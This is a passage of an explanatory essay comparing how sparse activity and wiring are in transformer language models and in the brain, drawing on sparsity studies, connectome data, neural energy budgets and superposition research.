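In models without exact zeros, sparsity can be measured by how many activations can be set to zero before the model gets worse. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) does this with a rule called *top-p*. The rule ranks the activations in a layer by absolute size, keeps the largest ones until their sizes add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has ten activations with sizes 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 20. With p at 0.8, the activations kept must add up to at least 16. The first three do, so the other seven become zero and the sparsity is 70%.

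The researchers applied the same p to every layer, tried a range of values, and measured accuracy on nine tests of language, common sense and factual knowledge. *Critical sparsity* is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives the critical sparsity of the intermediate activations, the gates, and the layer's input from the residual stream, each tested separately.

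| Model | Intermediate | Gate | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma3-27B, instruction-tuned | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 40% | 54% |

Gemma3-27B thus needs about a quarter of its intermediate activations for any one token, and LLaMA3.1-8B needs about half. Larger models usually tolerate more sparsity, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5-3B tolerates 71% sparsity, while the 7B version tolerates only 61%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, leaves Gemma3-27B's architecture unchanged but reduces the share of intermediate activations it needs from about a quarter to 16%.

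Critical sparsity also depends on the task, so no single percentage describes how sparse a model is. LLaDA-8B is a language model that fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The critical sparsity of its intermediate activations ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

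Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more. Gemma3-27B poses a technical problem because a few of its activations seem to be so large that they dominate the sum. Rounding can then make the smallest ones count as zero even when p is 1. The researchers expect frontier models to be sparser still, but the largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters.

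Some recent models have gone back to exact zeros by using squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.73% of feed-forward activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid that combines attention and feed-forward layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The figure hardly varied with the text and never fell below 91.76% in 256 batches. In a small GPT-style transformer with 162 million parameters, also measured in the paper, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

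A model's share of exact zeros is a lower bound on its critical sparsity, because zeroing a value that is already zero changes nothing. The critical sparsity of Nemotron-H-8B must therefore be at least 92.7%, compared with 52% for LLaMA3.1-8B, a model of about the same size. The two models also differ in architecture and training, but the gap suggests that the choice of activation function has a large effect on how sparse a transformer becomes.

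### Attention and the residual stream

Attention has no obvious counterpart to a feed-forward unit. For each token, an attention layer scores the available tokens and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

where sⱼ is the score of token j. Exponentials are always positive, so every token that the layer can see gets some weight, however small. Language models block the view of later tokens, and only those get a weight of exactly zero. When engineers describe an attention pattern as sparse, they usually mean that a few tokens receive most of the weight. That concerns which parts of the text the model uses, and it has no direct equivalent in a count of active neurons. *IRIS* (2026) meets the same difficulty in vision transformers. It borrows a measure of orientation selectivity from studies of V1, notes that transformers do not have clear-cut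 units to apply it to, and therefore tries three different definitions of a unit.

The residual stream is the densest part of a transformer, and the layer inputs in the table are the closest measurement of how many of its entries matter. Gemma3-1B can lose 29% of these entries and Gemma3-27B can lose 51%, so they need about 70% and 50% of them, respectively. However, individual entries may be the wrong units to count, because a network can represent a feature as a direction across many entries. Sparse autoencoders can rewrite the same dense list of entries as a sum of a few features.

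Removing more entries soon makes a model's predictions worse. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that zeroes the smallest inputs to a model's weight matrices. They measured the damage by perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. For Llama3-8B, perplexity was 6.75 with all inputs, 6.88 with a quarter of them zeroed, 8.34 with half and 11.62 with 60%. Perplexity rose less for Mistral-7B, from 5.49 with all inputs to 6.90 with 60% zeroed.

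Xu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a small set of activations that stay the same for every input. This brought Llama3-8B down to 7.83 at 50% sparsity and 9.63 at 60%. They took the idea from spontaneous firing in the brain, and the result resembles Lehky and colleagues' description of the cortex, with selective changes on top of a stable background. The experiment shows only that a constant offset helps a model trained with dense activations, and a model that is sparse from the start of training may not need one.

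### Mixture of experts

The experts in a mixture of experts are small feed-forward networks that replace the single one in a layer. A small component called the router scores all the experts for each token, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores. The output is

y = Σ wᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) contrasts this with the gates in a gated layer, which adjust single units, while a router switches whole blocks of units on or off.

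Szatkowski and colleagues tested two open mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE-7B-A1B uses 8 of 64 experts per token, or 12.5%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, or 6.25%. The models skip the computation for the other experts, so entire blocks of units are exactly zero.

The units inside a chosen expert can be sparse too. If Qwen3-30B-A3B can drop 70% of the intermediate activations in each of its eight chosen experts, it needs 30% of 6.25%, or about 2%, of its feed-forward units for each token. The 70% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since Szatkowski and colleagues found that experts tolerate about as much sparsity as ordinary feed-forward layers. Critical sparsity for intermediate activations ranged from 44% to 84% across the dense models they tested. Applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, that range would mean the model needs between 1% and 3.5% of its feed-forward units per token.

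The 2% is similar to the share of cortical neurons that respond to a natural image (0.5 to 2.5%), but the two figures use different thresholds. Experimenters count a neuron when its response exceeds half of its own peak or differs statistically from its background activity. The 2% is the share of units required to keep the model accurate, whether or not each one is near its own peak.

The figures also have different denominators. Doubling the number of experts while still using eight per token would halve the active share without changing the amount of computation per token. Cortical figures come from a patch of tissue devoted to one sense. The active share of the whole brain would be a fairer comparison for the 2%, but nobody has measured it reliably.

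The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the share of experts used again depends on the length of the time window. If Qwen3's router picked experts at random, ten tokens would use nearly half of them and a hundred tokens almost all. Real routers choose certain experts more often for certain kinds of text, so the true shares are probably lower.

### Designs that aim for sparse activity

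Some researchers build sparsity into training instead of imposing it afterwards. Li and colleagues trained transformers that keep only the k largest activations in each feed-forward layer, and with a reasonable k these performed as well as ordinary transformers. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the absolute size of the activations, similar to the one in Olshausen and Field's model of V1. The resulting models have fewer than 30 nonzero units per layer on average, which would be under 1% even in a layer as narrow as T5-Base's, with 3,072 units. The number varies widely between tokens. Within a single layer, the token that activates the most units often activates more than ten times as many as the average token.

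Dragon Hatchling goes further in imitating the brain. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a link between transformers and models of the brain. Its neurons have only positive or zero activity. The network keeps its working memory in the strength of connections between neurons, and a connection grows stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in the other. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it rivals transformers based on the 2019 GPT-2 design on language and translation tasks, given the same number of parameters and the same training data.

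About 5% of the model's neurons are active at a time, although training does not force activity to be sparse. The share depends on how predictable the input is. The researchers trained a version with 65,536 neurons on sequences in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second of its four layers, 4.0 to 7.5% of the neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% while it repeated.

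Kosowski and colleagues also found connections that seem to stand for concepts. One grew stronger whenever a text mentioned a currency, whether in English ("British Pound") or in French ("livre sterling"). They compared its values on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics. Across all possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the value was higher for the currency sentence about 95% of the time. They attribute this selectivity to sparse activity. The example supports premise 2 to some extent, because the connection keeps its meaning across two languages. But they found it by searching for connections that could be used to tell such sentences apart, so it doesn't show how common these connections are or whether a dense network would have fewer.

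### One measure for cortex and networks

The cleanest comparison would apply a single measure of sparseness to neurons and artificial units that respond to the same images. Two papers from 2016 did this for convolutional networks, the kind that dominated computer vision before transformers. Both used the data of Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, who had recorded 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques viewing 806 images of objects. The measure was excess kurtosis:

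K = mean((r − m)⁴) / s⁴ − 3

where r is a response, m the mean response and s the standard deviation. K is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few responses are far stronger than the rest. Like the ratio a, it needs no cut-off for activity.

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) examined the 674 units with the highest peak responses in each of the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Their population sparseness was similar to that of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex. The main difference was that population sparseness was higher than lifetime sparseness in the monkeys, but lower in every layer examined in both networks. Tripp attributes this difference to a minority of units that responded to very few images.

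Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, found the same reversal in most of their comparisons but drew the opposite conclusion, that the network's code is fundamentally different from the monkey's and its population responses are less sparse. They measured whole layers, the largest with 100,352 units, and also showed the network 50,000 photographs. Both kinds of sparseness rose as they added units and images, and leveled off only at around 10,000 units or images. The monkey values, from a few hundred neurons and images, may therefore be too low. The two papers disagree more about interpretation than about data, and neither supports the claim that cortex is many times sparser.

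Some of the similarity comes from the design of the networks. Neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that respond to few shapes also tend to respond to few textures. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) found the same correlation in the later layers of VGG-16, but it was even stronger in a copy of the network with random weights. In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured sparseness only in networks and attributed it partly to ReLU. AlexNet became much less sparse when they replaced ReLU with a smooth function. When they forced layers to be sparser, the units came to prefer textures with the statistical structure of natural images, as neurons in the higher visual areas V2 and V4 do. This is modest evidence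 that sparsity can affect what a network represents.

No published study appears to have applied the same measure of sparseness to both cortex and a transformer. *IRIS* comes close but is about orientation. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* applies the tools of network neuroscience to two Gemma 3 models and finds that several properties have values close to those of cortex, but these properties describe how features group together, not how many are active.

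### Cortex and transformer side by side

There is no common measure, so the best available comparison matches figures based on similar rules for counting a unit as active. The cortical entries below come from the recordings in rats, mice and macaques.

| What counts as active | Cortex | Transformer feed-forward units |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity at all | at most 7% in 15 ms, nearly 20% in 50 ms, over 80% in 1 s | 2.7% in T5-Base, 7% in Nemotron-H-8B, 18% in a small GPT, nearly 100% with SiLU or GELU |
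| The strongest units needed for 99% of full accuracy | 30–40% | 16–56% in Gemma3, LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 |
| A response that passes an experimenter's test | 0.5–12% | no comparable count |

By the first rule, ReLU layers are about as sparse as cortex or sparser. The table uses a window of 15 milliseconds for cortex, the shortest time that Rolls allows for one stage of the visual system, which gives the brain its sparsest figure. Even then, cortex only matches Nemotron-H-8B, and T5-Base is sparser. Layers with SiLU or GELU are far denser by this rule, but it counts activations that barely affect the output.

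The second rule avoids that problem. Tang and colleagues' decoder needed the strongest 30 to 40% of responses in macaque V1 to keep 99% of its accuracy, and Szatkowski and colleagues set the same 99% target for their models. To meet it, Gemma3-27B needs 26% of its intermediate activations and LLaMA3.1-8B needs 48%, so the share of active units in gated layers is comparable to that in cortex. The comparison is rough because the decoder used responses from one brain area to identify one image among 2,250, while the language models lost activations in every layer at once, which lets errors build up.

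Advocates of premise 1 quote low figures for the cortex that come from the third rule, the half-peak count. Nobody seems to have applied this rule to a transformer. It would probably give a very small share of active units there too, because it gets stricter as inputs are added and a language model's test set can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

By the second rule, a mixture of experts is sparser than cortex if we count all its experts, and comparable if we count only the chosen ones. The residual stream is denser than cortex, since the models usually need about half or more of its entries. Attention has no units that can fairly be compared to neurons. For activity, then, premise 1 is true of the residual stream but not of transformers in general.

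## Connections, parameters and energy

Premise 1, the claim that brains are sparser than transformers, is better supported for connections than for activity. Most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them, while each feed-forward unit in an ordinary transformer takes input from every entry of the residual stream. The size of the difference depends on which connections count as possible.

### Wiring density

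The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, a cortical neuron forms about 7,000 synapses on average, for a total of 150 trillion. If any neuron could connect to any other, a cortical neuron would use about one in 12 million of its possible connections.

Most neurons outside the cortex have far fewer inputs. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) gives about 4 excitatory inputs for a cerebellar granule cell, the most common type of neuron in the brain. A Purkinje cell, which receives the granule cells' output, has about 26,000 active inputs.

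Nearby neurons connect much more often, at rates of up to about 5% in work cited by Hunter and colleagues. *Making BREAD* describes this dense local and sparse distant wiring as a way to save energy while keeping any two neurons only a few connections apart. If each neuron contacted 7,000 others and no two shared a contact, a neuron could reach 49 million cells in two steps and 343 billion in three, which is more than the brain contains. Real neurons share many contacts, so some paths must be longer.

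Connectomes, which map the individual synapses in a piece of nervous tissue, show why connection density can mislead. The FlyWire project mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. If we count only pairs of neurons that share at least five synapses, a fly neuron has about 20 input partners, and about one in 6,000 possible connections exists. The fly's brain is about 2,000 times more densely connected than the human brain, although each of its neurons has far fewer partners. Density falls as a brain grows unless its neurons gain partners in proportion, so the human brain's low density mostly reflects its number of neurons.

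The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The edges of the block cut through many axons (the neurons' output fibres), so the map cannot give complete counts of inputs. It does show that neurons with similar response preferences connect more often than other pairs, even when the comparison is limited to cells that pass close enough to form a synapse. The cortex may therefore store some of what it has learned or inherited in which connections exist, as well as in how strong they are.

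A feed-forward unit in Gemma3-27B has 5,376 inputs, about as many as a cortical neuron. But these inputs are all the entries of the residual stream, and the unit's output weights also connect to every entry, so the layer's connection density is 100%.

The result changes if one treats the model as neuroscientists treat a brain, as a single network in which any unit could connect to any other. Gemma3-27B has 62 layers, each with 21,504 feed-forward units and 5,376 entries in the residual stream, for a total of about 1.67 million nodes. Leaving attention aside, about 0.5% of the possible connections among these nodes exist, because units in different layers are not directly connected.

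| System | Inputs per unit | Share of possible connections |
|---|---|---|
| Human cortical neuron | about 7,000 synapses | 1 in 12 million |
| Fruit fly neuron | about 20 partners | 1 in 6,000 |
| Gemma3-27B feed-forward unit, whole model | 5,376 | 1 in 190 |
| Gemma3-27B feed-forward unit, own layer | 5,376 | all |

The brain is sparser by either measure. However, a unit in the first layer of Gemma3-27B can influence every unit in the later layers through the residual stream, which works like a shared cable. A brain has no obvious equivalent and needs a separate fibre for each long-distance contact.

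A fully connected brain would also be impossible to power. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that energy use per synapse stays almost constant as a region of a mammal's cortex develops, and that synapses often use most of the cortex's energy. If energy use rose in proportion to the number of synapses, a human brain with every possible connection would need roughly a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Brains would therefore need sparse wiring whether or not it helped them form concepts.

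### Synapses, weights and experience

A brain has far more connections per piece of experience than a language model does. The table compares a person who has lived for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, with two open models. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that Meta released in 2024.

| Learner | Connections | Experience | Connections per second or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 32 | 100 trillion synapses | 1 billion seconds | 100,000 |
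| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights | 15.6 trillion tokens | 0.026 |
| Gemma3-27B | 27 billion weights | 14 trillion tokens | 0.002 |

A second of life contains more information than a token, but probably not enough to close the gap. To match Llama's ratio of parameters to tokens, a person would have to take in about 4 million tokens every second. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) estimates that an image carries about as much information as a few hundred or a thousand tokens. Ten entirely new images per second, at a thousand tokens each, would give a person ten synapses per token, still nearly 400 times Llama's ratio. Most of what people see repeats what they saw a moment before, so the true ratio is higher.

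Branwen suggests that this imbalance may help explain why people generalise well. A network is *overparameterised* when it has many more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. Very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones, even though they can memorise the data. Branwen proposes that brains are an extreme case. They would learn from small, varied sets of experiences by making large, disruptive changes to their connections, which would keep them from settling on the nearest solution that fits. After many such changes, they would reach a simpler and more general rule.

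This idea is based on *grokking*, which researchers have seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. The network first memorises its training problems and fails on new ones. Much later, when its training error is already near zero, it begins to solve new problems too. Branwen suggests that childhood resembles a long version of this process, which would explain why children develop in spurts and why adults remember so little of their early years.

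Engineers could test the proposal by training a dense language model with perhaps 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million words, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The model should perform poorly for most of its training and memorise little, but then generalise much better than current models. After training, engineers should be able to cut it down to a much smaller network. A cheaper test would use arithmetic. Researchers would pick out the hardest problems and look for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as training grows, even if average performance gets worse.

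Branwen calls the whole idea "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. The proposal explains human generalisation without relying on sparse activity. Branwen also prefers a dense network and considers one kind of sparsity, a mixture of experts, risky because it reduces the effective number of parameters and the connections among them.

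Trenton Bricken starts from the opposite premise, saying in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* that language models are "dramatically underparameterized". The world contains an enormous number of distinct things, most of them rare. A model that has to predict the whole internet has too few parameters to represent each one separately, so it packs them together through superposition, which causes some interference between them. A larger model would have cleaner representations.

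Bricken's reasoning about models also applies to brains, because people live in the same varied world. In the same interview, Bricken estimates that the human brain has 30 to 300 trillion synapses and GPT-4 around a trillion parameters, but warns that synapses and parameters do not correspond one to one. This comparison suggests that a brain has more capacity than a model, but still not enough to represent everything separately. Many neurons would then probably help represent several unrelated things, and a brain with more neurons would probably keep those things apart better.

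Branwen and Bricken disagree less than their wording suggests, because Branwen compares parameters with the amount of training data, while Bricken compares them with the number of things worth representing. A network with a million weights and a thousand training photographs is overparameterised in Branwen's sense, but it may still have too few units to give every object in the world its own. Both also expect larger models to learn more from the same data.

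The two views differ on the effect of removing connections from an adult brain. If Branwen is right, much of the network is no longer needed once learning ends, and careful pruning should do little harm. If brains are short of room, pruning should damage knowledge of rare things first, because the remaining connections would have to store more. Some people recover well after losing half their brain early in life, which fits Branwen's view, but this is weak evidence of spare capacity in adults because a young brain can still relearn what it has lost.

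### Why a synapse is not a parameter

All these ratios count one synapse as one weight, but a synapse could hold more or less information than a weight. It may hold less, because engineers usually store a weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, while *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse* cites growing evidence that a typical excitatory synapse has only a limited number of discrete states. Many synapses may also be inactive. Howarth and colleagues assume that 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells are silent after learning.

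A synapse may also hold more than a weight. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that a synapse's behaviour changes over time and depends on its position on the receiving cell. It concludes that nobody knows how to express a synapse's complexity in bytes, or even whether the synapse is the right unit to count. Branwen mentions a view that each synapse is worth thousands of parameters.

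A transformer also applies the same weights to every token in a passage, so what it learns at one position is available at all the others. A synapse stays in one place, so the visual cortex needs many separate cells with similar inputs to detect the same edge anywhere in view, and much of its wiring repeats the same information. Bricken points out that genes also supply some of the brain's structure before any experience. An estimate of 100,000 synapses per second of life therefore doesn't show that a brain has 100,000 free parameters to set each second.

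### The cost of a spike

The best theoretical argument for sparse activity comes from the brain's energy supply. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, or about 20 watts. Cells use this energy in the form of ATP, a molecule they make using glucose and oxygen. After each spike, pumps in the cell's outer membrane use ATP to push out the sodium that came in. The receiving cells must do the same after each signal they receive.

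Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) added up these energy uses for rodents. They estimated that spikes use 47% of signalling energy and that the effects of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, on receiving cells use 34%. They concluded that an energy-efficient brain would have at most 15% of its neurons active at once.

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapts the energy budget to humans. It estimates that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, more than three times as many as in a rat, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. The cortex has 19 billion neurons, and its energy supply provides each with about 3 billion ATP per second. Half of this, 1.5 billion, is available to the ion pumps. They need 1.14 billion to keep neurons and their supporting cells ready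 to signal, even if nothing fires, which leaves about 0.35 billion for spikes. The pumps use 2.2 billion for each spike, so the average neuron can fire only about 0.16 times per second, or once every six seconds.

Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds (50 per second) as a strong signal. The energy supply then allows only 1 in 312 neurons (0.3%) to signal strongly at once, even if all the others are silent. Energy use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, which suggests that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons there (1.6% to 4%) can be strongly active. But if 3% of the neurons in every active region fired at that rate, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

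The result is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Changing the pumps' share of the energy from 50% to 40% lowers the sustainable rate to 0.02 spikes per second, and using the highest published figure for glucose use raises it to 0.51, although Lennie says that no single source of error has a large effect. If several assumptions are changed to give less energy per spike, the rate reaches 0.94, and about one neuron in 53 could be strongly active.

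Later measurements lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, from work on squid, that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. Howarth and colleagues used newer recordings from mammals, which put the figure at only 1.24 times, and lowered the spikes' estimated share of signalling energy in rat cortex from 47% to 21%. The same correction to Lennie's estimate for human neurons would raise the firing rate that the energy supply can sustain from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, and the share of strongly active neurons from 0.3% to about 0.4%. The change is small because most of the energy a spike requires is used in the cells that receive it. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that earlier estimates may have understated the energy needed to recycle the tiny packets that hold transmitter. It is therefore still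 reasonable to estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons are strongly active in the human cortex as a whole.

This affects the comparison of activity, which relied on recordings from animals. Neurons in rat auditory cortex averaged 4.9 spikes per second before any sound was played, about 30 times Lennie's figure for people. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in human cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If each spike takes more energy in humans, a similar energy supply per neuron allows fewer spikes.

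At 0.16 spikes per second, at most 0.24% of human cortical neurons would fire in 15 milliseconds, and at most 1.6% in 100 milliseconds. Both are below the 2.7% of units that are nonzero in T5-Base. The energy budget therefore supports premise 1 in humans better than recordings support it in rats, but this support depends on a calculation that nobody has confirmed by counting spikes across the human cortex.

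The cortex should also use only a small share of its synapses, the counterpart of a transformer's parameters, at any one time. Lennie assumes that half of a neuron's synapses fail to transmit any given spike, so at this firing rate less than 1% of cortical synapses would transmit anything in 100 milliseconds. A dense transformer applies all the weights in its layers to every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, applies about a tenth. The gap between cortex and transformers would be several times smaller at the firing rates of rats.

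### The most efficient share of active neurons

A limited supply shows how much activity a brain can afford. A separate calculation asks how much activity would represent the most for each unit of energy. Suppose a share p of the neurons is active, and an active neuron uses r times as much energy for signalling as it costs to keep a neuron ready. When the population is large, the number of patterns it can form per unit of energy depends on

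[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] / (1 + rp)

The numerator grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns and is largest when half of the neurons are active. The denominator is the energy used. When signalling takes a lot of energy, r is large and the best p is small.

Lennie estimates that firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds takes more than 100 times as much energy as staying ready to fire, which makes it most efficient for about 3% of neurons to be active. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, used the same kind of formula and got 30 to 40%. They assumed that active neurons fire only 3 or 4 times per second and that each neuron needs ten supporting cells, which together put the ratio of firing energy to resting energy, r, between 1.3 and 2.1. Lennie's figures imply about one supporting cell per neuron. Changing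 only that assumption raises r to between about 5 and 6 and lowers the most efficient share of active neurons to roughly 20 to 23%.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the firing rate assumed for active neurons. Wang and colleagues use the average rate of a whole population, which makes activity appear to use little energy. Still, their result shows that energy efficiency alone does not require 1% activity, because the most efficient share of active neurons is small only if those neurons fire fast.

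Levy and Calvert, in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), estimate that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation (combining inputs within neurons) and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. They categorize energy use differently from earlier researchers, so their ratio is not directly comparable with Howarth and colleagues' percentages. The ratio still suggests that a brain can save the most energy by sending fewer signals and keeping connections short.

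### Whether brains learn 10,000 times more cheaply

Digital chips have a similar problem. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A chip can reduce the difference by reusing each number it fetches. If it fetches a weight once and applies it to a thousand tokens, the energy spent fetching that weight falls by a factor of a thousand per token. A synapse avoids the problem because it stores its strength where it uses it.

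This difference in hardware is one reason to be cautious about energy comparisons. In *Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition*, hillz claims that brains learn about 10,000 times more efficiently than modern AI training runs. The figure for the brain is sound, because 20 watts for 28 years is 4.9 megawatt-hours. A training run that needed 10,000 times as much energy would use about 50 gigawatt-hours.

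Published figures for training give smaller ratios. Training GPT-3, from 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, about 260 times as much energy as the brain uses. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for Llama 3.1 405B. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that is 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or 4,400 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling and other equipment. Newer and larger models may well have used more than 10,000 times as much.

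These ratios compare one person's entire life with one successful training run. The brain's total includes sleep, movement and everything else the brain does, which makes the brain look less efficient at learning than it is. But that total leaves out the rest of the body and the evolution that shaped the brain's starting point. The model's total usually leaves out failed experiments. A company can also copy a trained model for millions of users, while every person has to learn afresh. Twenty-eight years of brain activity in 10,000 people would use the same 50 gigawatt-hours.

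Dividing each energy total by the amount of language learned from also shrinks the difference, and may reverse it. Llama used about 5 joules of chip energy per training token. If a person meets a billion words by the age of 28, a generous estimate, the brain uses about 18 joules per word. Much of that energy goes to things other than language, but the calculation shows that the gap in the totals comes from people needing far fewer words, since their brains do not clearly use less energy per word.

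The share of the gap due to hardware depends on how much computation a brain performs. The post cites Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for its claim, but that report estimates computing power, not the energy used in learning. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for one estimation method. Llama's training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The table splits the 4,400-fold difference into two factors.

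| Assumed operations per second in the brain | Extra operations in Llama's training | Brain's advantage in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4,300 times | none |
| 10¹⁵ | 43 times | 100 times |
| 10¹⁷ | fewer than the brain | 10,000 times |

With the middle estimate, hardware accounts for a factor of about 100 and the amount of computation for about 43. At the ends of the range, either factor could account for the whole difference. Neither factor measures sparsity directly. A brain might use fewer operations because its activity is sparse or because it learns from less data.

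A trained model uses less energy to answer a typical short prompt than a person who spends ten minutes on the answer. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and that August Google reported 0.24 for a median text prompt to its Gemini apps. A human brain uses those amounts in 61 and 43 seconds. Long tasks for AI agents can take many times as much energy as a short prompt.

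### What energy can and cannot explain

Saving energy is a good reason for brains to be sparse, but it is unrelated to how they represent concepts. The formula for the most energy-efficient share of active neurons is based on the number of patterns a population can form. It would give the same result if the brain assigned patterns to things at random, so that the patterns for "cow" and "horse" were no more alike than those for "cow" and "table". Such a code would use little energy, but it would be useless for applying knowledge about cows to horses.

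Energy use also can't be used to tell when a brain is learning something reusable. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that active tasks take only about 5% more energy than rest. Most of the brain's energy goes to keeping it running, regardless of the task.

Pressure to save energy can also lead to solutions other than sparse activity. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* trained networks with loops in their wiring to keep energy use low. Minimising the input that reached each unit saved more energy overall than penalising the units' activity. The networks reduced that input by learning to predict what their senses would receive and cancelling the part they expected. Prediction could plausibly encourage useful representations, but the benefit would then come from prediction rather than from sparse activity.

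An advocate of premise 2 can reply that a tight energy budget forces a brain to find reusable features. It may, but only by limiting how many features are active, and a limit imposed for another reason can have the same effect. Olshausen and Field's model of V1 learned edges under a penalty on activity, although it ran on an ordinary computer, where inactive units saved no energy.

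## Sparse features inside dense activations

In Olshausen and Field's model of V1, each feature has its own unit, so limiting the number of active features also limits the number of active units. In a transformer, a feature, meaning any property of the input that the network represents, can be a direction across many units, which is a fixed pattern of high and low activations. Nearly all the units can then be active while the network uses very few of its features, so counting active units doesn't measure how many features are in use.

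Two units are enough for an example. Suppose a network has to represent three features with them, and gives each feature a direction 120 degrees away from the other two:

A = (0.97, 0.26), B = (−0.71, 0.71), C = (−0.26, −0.97)

When only A is present, both units are nonzero, so 100% of the units are active even though only one of the three features is. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. When A is at full strength, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the layer reads all three features exactly.

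If A and B are present together, the layer reads each at only half its strength. If all three are present at full strength, they cancel out and both units are zero. Researchers call this *interference*. It seldom matters if the features are rare. When each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with 57% when each is present in half of the inputs.

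The count of active units also depends on the choice of axes. If all three directions turn by 15 degrees, A can lie exactly along the first unit and leave the second at zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that such a turn doesn't change the network's behaviour if the weights turn with it. This applies to the residual stream, where no activation function acts on each entry separately, so the share of nonzero entries there is a poor guide to how many features are in use. In a feed-forward layer, σ does act on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units and a count of active units more meaningful.

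### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would learn to overlap its features without being designed to. They used made-up data, so that they knew the true features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

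h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back by the same multiplication as in the two-unit example, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

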